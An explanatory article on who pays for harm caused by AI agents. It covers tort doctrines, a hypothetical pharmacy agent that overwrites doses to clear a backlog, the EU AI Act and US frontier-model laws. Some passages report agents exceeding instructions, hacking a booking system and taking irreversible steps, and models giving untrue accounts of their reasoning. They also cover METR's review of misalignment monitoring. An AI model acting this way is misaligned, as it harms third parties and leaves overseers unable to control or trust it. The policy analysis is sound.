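# Who Should Answer for Harm Caused by AI: Design Duties, Named Responsible Parties and Major-Hazard Rules

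## The people behind an AI system and the ways law makes them pay

AI liability law determines who must compensate people harmed by AI systems and what those people must prove. It consists mostly of older rules about careless conduct, defective goods and dangerous activities. It has become more urgent as AI agents spread. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes these agents as systems that interact with their environment independently, often with little or no human oversight. Besides making recommendations, an agent can send orders, change records and make payments. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) gives a minor example from Australia, where a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else.

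### A pharmacy case

A hypothetical case with higher stakes shows the legal difficulty. A pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to handle its orders. A software firm, the integrator, built the agent on a large developer's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The pharmacy chain tells the agent to clear a backlog of orders. The agent does so but overwrites the dose instructions on some prescriptions. The wrong doses injure 20 patients, who each lose $2 million, for a total of $40 million. The integrator can pay $2 million, the pharmacy chain $15 million, and the developer the whole sum.

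Nobody at the three firms wanted this to happen, and each firm can blame the other two. If the patients win only against the integrator and the pharmacy chain, they can collect at most $17 million, or $850,000 each. The integrator can lose no more than its $2 million, however many patients its product injures, so it has less reason to guard against the worst accidents. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

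### What each party knows and controls

The supply chain behind such an agent includes more than three firms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a non-binding statement of July 2026 on how existing English law applies to AI. It counts data suppliers, developers, integrators, hosting companies, users and affected outsiders in that chain, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer who advised the drafters.

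A data supplier knows where its data came from and can control its quality, but often doesn't know what a developer will build with it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch at every later step in the supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations and recorded failures but not how customers will use the models. Integrators are often smaller and less technically able, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Deployers understand their own business and what a failure there would mean, but may never hear about weaknesses found earlier in the chain.

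In the pharmacy case, the developer could have trained its model to stop and ask before altering records. The integrator could have denied the agent access to the dose field, and the pharmacy chain could have had a pharmacist check every changed prescription. The patients could have done nothing to prevent the harm. People harmed in AI incidents are often third parties like them, not users of the system, according to research reviewed in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026).

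Firms along the chain are ignorant of some risks because other firms deliberately keep what they know confidential, and some ignorance is unavoidable because a risk may arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a developer cannot fully anticipate dangers that appear only once someone gives the model particular tools in a particular workplace, while the integrator depends on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds that deployers need a way to report problems to the supplier that can fix them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK government has warned that without such exchanges, businesses may be "on the hook" for upstream risks that they can neither fully understand nor mitigate.

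Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should not put the whole burden on one party, because that party would then be responsible for things it could not know about or control. They would keep the deployer primarily responsible and give the others duties based on what each contributed and could have prevented. Their argument is about regulatory duties and is weaker for compensation, since a firm that could not have prevented an accident may still be able to insure against it and pay. Microsoft funds the project behind their work and, as a supplier of models and cloud services, has an interest in who is held responsible.

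### What a victim must prove

Contracts between the firms usually decide which of them bears a loss. The patients have no contract with the developer or the integrator, so they must rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, which applies even between strangers, to claim against those firms.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In English law, the patients must prove that a firm owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The usual test of causation is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the failure. In a claim against the integrator, for instance, the patients would have to show that a reasonable firm would have locked the dose field and that a lock would have prevented the injuries.

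Under product liability, the patients do not have to prove anything about the firm's conduct. They must show that the product was defective, which in Europe means less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injuries. According to Wendehorst's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the European rules in 2021 covered only defects that existed when the product left the producer's hands, and some countries excused a producer if the science of the day could not have revealed the defect. That excuse brings product liability close to negligence. The pharmacy agent may not count as a product in Britain, because it is pure software, which Whittaker says probably falls outside the British statute on defective goods. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, plans to review the point.

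Under strict liability, the victim must prove that an activity or object on the law's list caused the harm and that the rule covers that kind of harm, but need not prove carelessness or a defect. Wendehorst's standard examples are aircraft, railways, ships and motor vehicles. A few defences may still apply, such as an extraordinary outside event. Many lawyers also call product liability "strict", but Wendehorst uses the word only for rules that require no defect. This would be the easiest claim for the patients, but a legislature or a court would first have to add ordering agents to the list.

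When more than one firm is liable, joint and several liability lets the patients collect the full award from any of them. The patients must still establish each firm's liability on one of the grounds above and show that the firms contributed to the same injury, but they need not prove how much each contributed. Suppose a court assigns half the responsibility to the integrator, 30% to the pharmacy chain and 20% to the developer. If each owed only its own share of the $40 million, they would owe $20 million, $12 million and $8 million. The integrator has only $2 million, so the patients would collect $22 million. Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect all $40 million from the developer, which may then recover $12 million from the pharmacy chain and $2 million from the integrator. If it does, the developer bears $26 million, made up of its own $8 million share and the $18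 million the integrator cannot pay, which the patients would otherwise have lost.

### Before and after the harm, in civil and criminal law

All of these rules apply after someone has suffered a loss. A legislature can also require tests, records or safeguards before a firm releases a system, and a regulator can enforce those requirements even if the system never hurts anyone. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that work on responsible AI has focused on prevention, through impact assessments, audits and the European Union's AI Act, and much less on compensation.

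The two kinds of rule overlap. Wendehorst describes "non-compliance liability", under which a firm that breaks a protective rule must compensate the people it was meant to protect. European data protection law works this way. Liability can also influence conduct in advance, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. The White House is relying on that effect, and wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. However, experts doubt that American law covers agents that go rogue.

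Civil claims of this sort seek money, and in common-law countries the victim usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state seeks to punish, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious crimes must also prove a guilty state of mind. An AI system has no intent or legal personality on which to base a prosecution, and its developer may not have been able to predict what it would do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) concludes that an agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. In the pharmacy case a prosecutor would probably need to prove that a manager knew of the danger and ran the agent anyway. Even a conviction might leave most of the $40 million unpaid.

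### Why AI strains these rules

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises the convention for machines such as cars and refrigerators. The person operating the machine is responsible for harm it causes, and the manufacturer is sometimes responsible when the machine departs from its specification. Both rules are hard to apply to AI. The pharmacy chain gave an innocent instruction, and the model has no specification precise enough to determine whether overwriting a dose field departs from it.

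Developers produce these models by machine learning, and even they often cannot trace an output back to a flaw in the code or a mistake in development. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, because, as Reed and colleagues note, it will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true. Victims also start with little information. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with the American securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. Those filings are written for investors, so the figure does not cover confidential reports to regulators, but an injured person cannot read those either.

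Behaviour that nobody intended raises a different problem. Reed and colleagues separate the goal, which a person sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. In the pharmacy case, the agent was given the goal "Clear the backlog" and altered the prescriptions to achieve it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that liability depends on foreseeability in every branch of law, and that some AI systems behave in ways that are not legally foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues, however, that so many incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible steps have been published that a deployer knows or ought to know this happens.

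Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered burns when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. On that approach, the patients would need to show only that injury of that general kind was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the exact overwriting. The newer evidence on agents has weakened the foreseeability objection since 2021, at least for familiar kinds of failure.

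When a machine replaces a person, victims can also lose a way to get compensation. If a careless clerk had changed the doses, the pharmacy chain would have been vicariously liable, meaning that an employer must pay for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. Whittaker explains that in English law no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Unless some other duty applies, the patients must show that the pharmacy chain or its staff were at fault. An expert group advising the European Commission proposed closing this gap by extending vicarious liability to machines that do the work of human helpers.

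The number of contributors makes causation harder to prove. Wendehorst imagines a smart watering system that floods a garden. The cause might lie in the system, in a humidity sensor that the owner bought separately, or in another company's weather data, and an update may have changed any of these since the sale. English courts have some ways round such problems, including asking whether a firm "materially contributed" to the damage. The taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying the ordinary tests to AI in general, but it counts opaque decisions and highly autonomous systems among the hardest cases.

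### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a learning machine causes harm and no human could predict or control it well enough to deserve the blame. The older problem of "many hands" arises when so many people in an organisation contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible for it. The pharmacy case has elements of both.

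Later writers have divided the gap up. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out four gaps that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021:

- nobody deserves blame for the harm;
- the people involved cannot explain the decision to others;
- citizens get no explanation from public bodies;
- nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

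Naming a person as responsible for an AI system does not necessarily help. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes "nominal responsibility", where the person formally in charge lacks the authority to intervene.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think that the gap cannot be closed, with "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. But whether injured people are compensated does not depend only on whether someone is to blame. Strict liability compensates people even when nobody wronged them, and people who were plainly wronged get nothing from a bankrupt wrongdoer. Lawyers therefore use a narrower term, "liability gap". The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, uses it for cases where no person or company is liable for what an AI system did.

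Legislatures and courts have ruled out some excuses. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check the results themselves, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). Without the excuse of autonomy, the three firms in the pharmacy case would still argue over which of them was careless. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the remaining gaps mainly in the liability of developers. In the pharmacy case, the developer is the only party that could pay every patient in full.

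### Three proposals and the case for negligence

One proposal is a design duty, which would legally require developers to look for risks and reduce them before release, even if no one has yet been harmed.

Another approach is to name the responsible party in advance. Legislators would specify by statute whether the developer, owner, deployer or user is liable, so that victims would not have to reconstruct what happened along the supply chain. Some writers have suggested making the AI system itself a legal person that can owe damages.

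Under the most demanding proposal, the law would treat some AI as a major hazard, as many countries treat nuclear plants. Whoever keeps or runs the system would have to pay for the harm it causes, even if no one proved they were at fault.

Some oppose all three because they think ordinary negligence law is enough. They expect courts to work out case by case what reasonable care means for AI, as they did for earlier technologies. The taskforce's statement leans this way for English law. David McIlwaine of Pinsent Masons says its core theme is that AI has not created a legal vacuum.

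## Reducing risk at the design stage

The first argument for a design duty is that money cannot repair some harms. Compensation does not bring back a patient who dies from a wrong dose, and some losses would exceed anything a firm could pay. Noema's essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* favours treating frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, but accepts that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that made it and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts to hear a claim.

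Acting early also costs less. If a developer trains its model once to stop and ask before altering records, every product built on the model benefits. Otherwise thousands of integrators and deployers would each have to discover the problem and build their own safeguard. But sometimes the integrator can act more cheaply. In the pharmacy case, it could have locked the dose field with an ordinary software permission, which is easier and more dependable than retraining a model. A sensible design duty would cover both developers and integrators.

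### Why the threat of lawsuits may be too weak

Kovac (2021) argues in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* that the threat of damages may not make firms careful enough if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, because they may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. Kovac concludes that the debate about controlling hazardous activities is ultimately about finding efficient safety rules before harm occurs.

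The underlying model comes from the economist Steven Shavell. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. A firm that can pay in full minimises x + p(x)h. It keeps spending until the next dollar of care reduces the expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1. A firm whose assets, y, are smaller than h can't lose more than y. It minimises x + p(x)y and stops at −p′(x)y = 1, so it spends less. The integrator has $2 million and the harm is $40 million, so to be worth spending, its last dollar of care must reduce the probability of an accident by 20 times as much as that of a firm that can pay in full.

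Suppose the lock costs $100,000 and would remove a 1% chance of the accident. It would prevent $400,000 in expected harm, so it is worth building. But it would save the integrator only $20,000 (1% of $2 million), so an integrator that cares only about profit will leave it out. A regulator that reliably inspects products before release could change this by fining the integrator $150,000 for a missing lock, an amount it can afford.

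Shavell argued in a 1984 article, cited by Kovac, that safety rules work better than liability when firms cannot pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to administer because courts have to act only after an accident. All of these conditions apply to AI. Developers may be unable to pay for a disaster, but they also know far more about their models than any regulator.

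Kovac's argument is theoretical and fits the integrator better than the developer. The developer in the pharmacy case can pay the whole $40 million, so it already has the right incentive if it expects to be held liable. The argument applies to a large developer only when the harm could exceed its assets.

If Kovac is right that the worst hazards are ones nobody contemplated, a rule written in advance cannot name them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report for the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, makes this objection to risk-based AI regulation in general. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology, and prefers rules for particular uses. This is a good objection to relying on lists of predicted failures, but many safeguards do not require predictions. A read-only dose field blocks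 every way of overwriting a dose, including ways nobody thought of. A cap on how many records an agent can change in an hour also limits the damage from unknown faults.

### Keeping key decisions with people

Kazantsev (2025), in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm*, proposes as a general safeguard that, wherever possible, only humans make key decisions about people's rights and legitimate interests. AI would give experts information but not replace them. Kazantsev, who works at Russia's Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives the example of an emergency release of water from a reservoir, where an algorithm comparing the economic costs of each option might rate flooding a village as acceptable.

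In the pharmacy case, the agent could still sort orders and prepare the paperwork, but a pharmacist would have to approve any change to a dose. Kazantsev argues that if people followed the rule, existing liability law could deal with the claims. The exceptions are robotic taxis, ships' autopilots and microsurgery robots, because their purpose is automation. A robotic taxi that still needs a driver, for example, saves no money. Kazantsev wants new liability rules for these cases.

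But many businesses could claim the same exception. The pharmacy chain presumably bought its agent so that staff would not have to go through the backlog. A pharmacist who has to approve hundreds of changes an hour may also start approving them without checking. The rule would work better if it set requirements for the design. For example, it could require the software to show the old and new doses side by side and hold the order until the pharmacist confirms the change.

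### What Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act turns the general idea into a procedure. It applies to "high-risk" systems and binds the provider, broadly the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name. In the pharmacy case that is the integrator. The developer's general-purpose model comes under a different chapter. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must run a continuous process throughout the system's life, which has six main parts:

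1. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The integrator should notice here that an agent with permission to edit prescriptions can change a dose.
2. It estimates how serious those risks are, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and later adds what it learns from monitoring the system on the market. A vague instruction such as "clear the backlog" is easy to foresee.
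3. It eliminates or reduces the risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The integrator would make the dose field read-only.
4. It adds controls, where appropriate, for risks that design cannot eliminate. If the agent really does need to edit doses, a pharmacist could approve each change.
5. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The pharmacy chain would learn which records the agent can alter and how to reverse a mistake.
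6. It tests the system before release, against measures and probability thresholds that it has set in advance. The integrator might run the agent on thousands of dummy orders and count the unauthorised changes.

The order of the third, fourth and fifth steps matters. A provider cannot simply put a warning in the manual if it could have designed the danger out.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit and initially leaves the judgement to the provider. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but legislators softened this to as far as technically feasible.

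The duty also does not apply yet. Providers were due to start complying on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An agent that only handles pharmacy orders probably falls outside both groups. If the integrator sold it as a tool for setting or checking doses, it might count as medical software and come under the later date.

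The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments only postponed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The missing standards are a good reason to delay enforcement, but they do not show that the six steps are excessive. A careful engineer would take most of those steps anyway.

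### Three American state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have instead targeted the developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 came first, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

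| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

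The developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

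Article 9 sets out the steps to follow but describes an acceptable result only loosely. Under the state laws, the developer sets its own thresholds, and the attorney general can penalise it for breaking its own framework. None of the three laws fixes a maximum level of risk or requires a regulator's approval before release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but S. 8828 replaced that version.

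The laws would also not cover the pharmacy accident. They deal with "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of the developer or user. Twenty patients receiving the wrong doses is below the threshold, and an ordinary mistake by an agent is probably not a listed kind of incident.

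Illinois's main innovation is its annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and cannot be paid based on the audit's result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

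The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers operate in all of them. Industry support suggests that the duties are workable, but it may also mean that they require little beyond what the largest developers were already doing. According to New York's bill, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

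### How a breached duty becomes liability

Fines go to the state, so the patients still need a claim of their own. S. 8828 gives them no right to sue for a breach of the RAISE Act, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so they would have to rely on the breach in an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product.

Many American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that type of accident. Others treat it as evidence for the jury to weigh. Either way, the patients must prove that the breach caused their injuries. A statute requiring a lock on dose fields would help them a great deal. The RAISE Act would help much less because it is meant to prevent catastrophes, but the documents it requires could still be useful. If the developer had warned in its published report that its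 model sometimes alters records to finish a task, neither the developer nor the integrator could easily call the accident unforeseeable.

A breached duty can also help show that a product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. In the United States, courts usually ask whether a safer alternative design existed. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The patients would have to show that the alternative was practical when the firm sold the product and that it would have prevented or reduced their injuries. The alternative's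 cost and any loss of usefulness would weigh against their claim.

The patients have a good case against the integrator. A read-only field is a standard feature of business software and would have stopped the overwriting. It would have cost $100,000, far less than the expected harm of $400,000. If the integrator had followed Article 9, its records would show whether it had considered a read-only field and, if so, why it had rejected the idea.

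The case against the developer is harder. The alternative design would be a model trained to stop and ask before changing a record. The patients would need experts to show that such training was possible at the time, that the retrained model would have stopped on these particular orders, and that it would not have become much worse at other work. Testing this requires access to the model and perhaps a great deal of computing power. The case would be easier in California, where the producer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once the victim shows that the design caused the injury. But some American courts still doubt that software is a product.

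A design duty therefore helps victims most when it requires something specific. A duty to publish a framework gives them documents to use as evidence, but a duty to install a particular safeguard can settle most of the argument about fault.

### Can anyone verify that a model is safe?

A legal duty to make AI safe has little force if nobody can tell whether a firm has met it. Testing can provide some evidence. If the integrator runs its agent on 10,000 dummy orders and sees no unauthorised dose changes, a standard statistical rule lets it be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A chain that handles a million orders a year could still have up to 300 wrong doses annually. The calculation also assumes that real orders resemble the dummy ones, which they may not during an unusual backlog.

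The general behaviour of a frontier model is much harder to verify. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to check one developer's account in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

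Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine its reasoning and see material withheld from the public, but the evaluator still could not confirm that the risk was low because of the safeguards. This is strong evidence against any law requiring developers to prove their models safe. The low risk will also be less reassuring as models become more capable.

The same review is evidence for outside checks. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who cannot certify that a model is safe may still be able to find out that a developer has overstated its precautions.

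Most design duties do not require proof of safety. Article 9, for example, requires suitable measures and an acceptable remaining risk. Anyone can check whether a dose field is locked, whether staff can reverse an agent's changes and whether the developer ran the tests it described. When nobody can verify the model itself, there is more reason to rely on limits outside it, which an inspector can test directly. The integrator and deployer control many of those limits, so a law aimed only at frontier developers will not cover them.

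### Do design duties become paperwork?

A firm can produce a long risk assessment without making its product any safer. The state laws are especially open to this criticism because developers write their own frameworks, and an undemanding one is easy to comply with. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face these duties, and a $3 million fine is less than 0.6%.

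One reply is that a developer that publishes a reassuring report takes on some legal risk, because all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A written threshold also gives employees something definite to cite when managers want to release a model that exceeds it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a shift from self-reporting by developers to independent verification.

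The audits address only part of the criticism. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The law mainly requires developers to have a framework, follow it and publish certain information, so an auditor could approve a developer that had followed a weak framework. Regulators of large chemical sites have stronger powers, since they examine the operator's safety report themselves and can stop a plant from operating. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether auditors will criticise the developers that hire them.

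Article 9 is less likely to become empty paperwork because it requires providers to change the product as well as produce documents. But it could still end up that way if regulators check only that a provider has filed the right records. The best protection is for someone to test the safeguards and for the firm to remain liable if they fail.

### Should compliance protect a firm from lawsuits?

In return for meeting these duties, many firms would like a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some liability if it meets stated standards. Under ordinary American law, a firm can use its compliance with a safety statute as evidence that it took reasonable care, but a court can still find it negligent, because a statute usually sets a minimum.

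New York and Illinois already have a form of protection that applies only to regulatory duties. New York's regulator can accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. The Illinois amendment goes further and would treat developers as complying with the whole Act if they followed federal rules that also required independent audits. Neither provision stops an injured person from suing for negligence.

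Several bills in 2025 and 2026 proposed protection from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

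The original version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have allowed private bodies approved by the attorney general to certify AI systems. Certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, backed the bill.

In Illinois, SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for the largest harms, such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have had to publish safety and transparency reports, and would have lost the protection if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies supported SB 315 that same year.

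There are serious arguments for a safe harbour. Without some protection, a developer's lawyers will want its risk assessments to be vague, because a frank one could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. With clear standards, smaller firms know what they must do and insurers can price cover more easily. Juries judge a design after seeing the injury it caused, so they may think a risk was obvious when it had looked remote beforehand. The RISE Act's point about professionals is also reasonable, since they are trained to check advice before acting on it and often know their client's circumstances better than a developer could.

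The main argument against a safe harbour is that someone still has to bear the loss. If one protected the developer in the pharmacy case, the patients could collect at most $17 million from the other two firms and would bear at least $23 million themselves. The RISE Act might have this effect if a pharmacist had been using the agent to serve patients, though perhaps not if the chain was simply running it to clear orders. SB 3444 would not apply to an accident this small. It would protect developers only in larger accidents, where victims are most likely to need a wealthy defendant.

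Shavell's comparison implies that a safe harbour does the most damage when developers know more than regulators. The standard will then omit some worthwhile precautions, and the threat of liability is what encourages developers to take them. If regulators know as much as firms do, they can write a standard that includes every worthwhile precaution, and little is lost by excusing firms that meet it. METR's review suggests that AI developers clearly know more than regulators. Publishing a framework is also little to ask in return for immunity when the developer has written the framework itself. A government that prefers lawsuits to new rules, as the White House does, would undermine its own policy by blocking the lawsuits.

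American regulators require clinical trials before they approve a drug, but most states still allow at least some legal claims over approved drugs. Michigan gave drug manufacturers broad immunity from such claims in the 1990s and repealed it in 2023. No American AI law yet requires anything as demanding as a clinical trial, so the case for complete immunity is weaker for AI than it was for medicines.

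Narrower protection is easier to defend. A legislature could bar victims from using a developer's voluntary risk assessments against it, but let them prove their case by other means. It could exempt compliant firms from punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond the victim's loss, but still make them pay compensation. It could also presume that a certified firm took reasonable care and allow the victim to prove otherwise. In the pharmacy case, that presumption would not protect an integrator that had left the dose field open, provided that the patients could obtain its design records.

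## Naming who must answer: developer, owner, deployer or user

Even if the patients obtain the integrator's design records and prove it was careless, they win a claim against a firm with only $2 million. To get compensation from the pharmacy chain or the developer, they need a separate case with separate evidence. Legislators could spare them most of this work by stating in advance who owes compensation when a particular kind of AI system causes harm.

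The patients would then know whom to sue. At present they know the pharmacy chain that sold them their medicine, but they have probably never heard of the integrator and cannot tell whose model it used. A named firm would have to pay first and pursue the others afterwards. It has the contracts and can get the logs, so it is much better placed than a patient to find out what went wrong.

Naming the responsible firm could also make insurance easier to buy, because insurers struggle to price the chance that a court will assign a firm some unknown share of the blame. Suppose a statute names the pharmacy chain, and the $40 million accident has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Cover would cost about $400,000 a year, the expected loss, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer took most of that $400,000 off the premium for an agent that could not edit doses, the chain would gladly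 pay the integrator $100,000 for the lock. The law can therefore improve a design by naming a firm that did not make it, as long as that firm knows what to ask for and has the bargaining power to get it.

Naming a responsible party would also settle a question that American courts have barely begun to address. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Until someone settles these questions, each firm gains by blaming another. If a payer is named, patients do not have to wait while the firms argue.

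### Four designs for the pharmacy case

A legislature can name one payer, rank several parties in a list, divide the loss according to how much control each party had, or make every responsible party liable for the whole loss. The table shows what would happen under each design if the patients won against every firm they could sue and nobody had insurance. As before, the shares are 50% for the integrator, 30% for the pharmacy chain and 20% for the developer.

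| Design | Who pays the patients | Patients recover |
|---|---|---|
| One named payer: the integrator | Integrator $2 million | $2 million |
| One named payer: the pharmacy chain | Chain $15 million | $15 million |
| One named payer: the developer | Developer $40 million | $40 million |
| Ranked list that stops at the first party at fault | Chain $15 million | $15 million |
| Ranked list that continues until the patients have full payment | Chain $15 million, integrator $2 million, developer $23 million | $40 million |
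| Shares in proportion to control | Integrator $2 million, chain $12 million, developer $8 million | $22 million |
| Joint and several liability | Developer $40 million, then recovers $14 million from the others | $40 million |

Making a single party pay is the simplest design, but how well it works depends on which party is named. The user in this case is whichever employee typed "clear the backlog", who has little money and no influence over the software. Naming the owner works for cars but is awkward for software, because the chain may only subscribe to the agent, while the integrator owns its code and the developer owns the model. Victims can easily find the deployer, and the developer can pay, but each knows only part of the risk.

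If the law named the pharmacy chain as the responsible party and required it to carry $40 million of insurance, the patients would be compensated in full.

### Kazantsev's ranked list

Kazantsev's ranked list is unusually detailed. It begins as a grid that sets developers, owners, users and others against two kinds of fault, intent and negligence. Kazantsev then adds the "customer", who commissions the system, and ranks seven parties in an order that depends on what the system could damage. The court works down the list, asking whether each party acted intentionally or negligently. It considers liability without fault only if it cannot establish anyone's fault.

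| What the AI system is or could harm | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Customer | Developer | Owner |
| Property | Customer | Developer | Owner |
| Personal or restricted data | Customer | Developer | User |
| Business operations | Owner | User | Regulator |
| Production and infrastructure | Owner | User | Customer |
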